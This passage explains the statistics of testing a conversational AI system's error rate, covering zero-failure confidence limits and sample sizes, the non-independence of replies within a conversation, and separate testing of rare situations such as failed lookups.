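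A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and replies are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A system with a true error rate of 1% would still show no errors in a test of 300 replies about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

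| Independent replies without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 replies raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%. A team needs about 475 replies to allow for one error and still claim a rate below 1%.

Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, because they share a dialogue state. Thirty-eight conversations with eight replies each give just over 300 replies. But if an error typically affects a whole conversation, they count as only 38 observations, and the limit is 7.6% instead of 1%. The simplest remedy is to run 300 different conversations and pick one reply at random from each. Running the same 60 requests five times is not a substitute, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

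The limit also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose that in live use 2% of replies follow a failed lookup, and the system states a false fact in 10% of those replies and 0.2% of the others. The overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.4%, and about half of the false facts follow failed lookups. A random sample of 300 replies would include only about six that follow a failed lookup. The team should therefore test failed lookups separately, with at least 300 injected faults, and then combine the two rates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs in live use.
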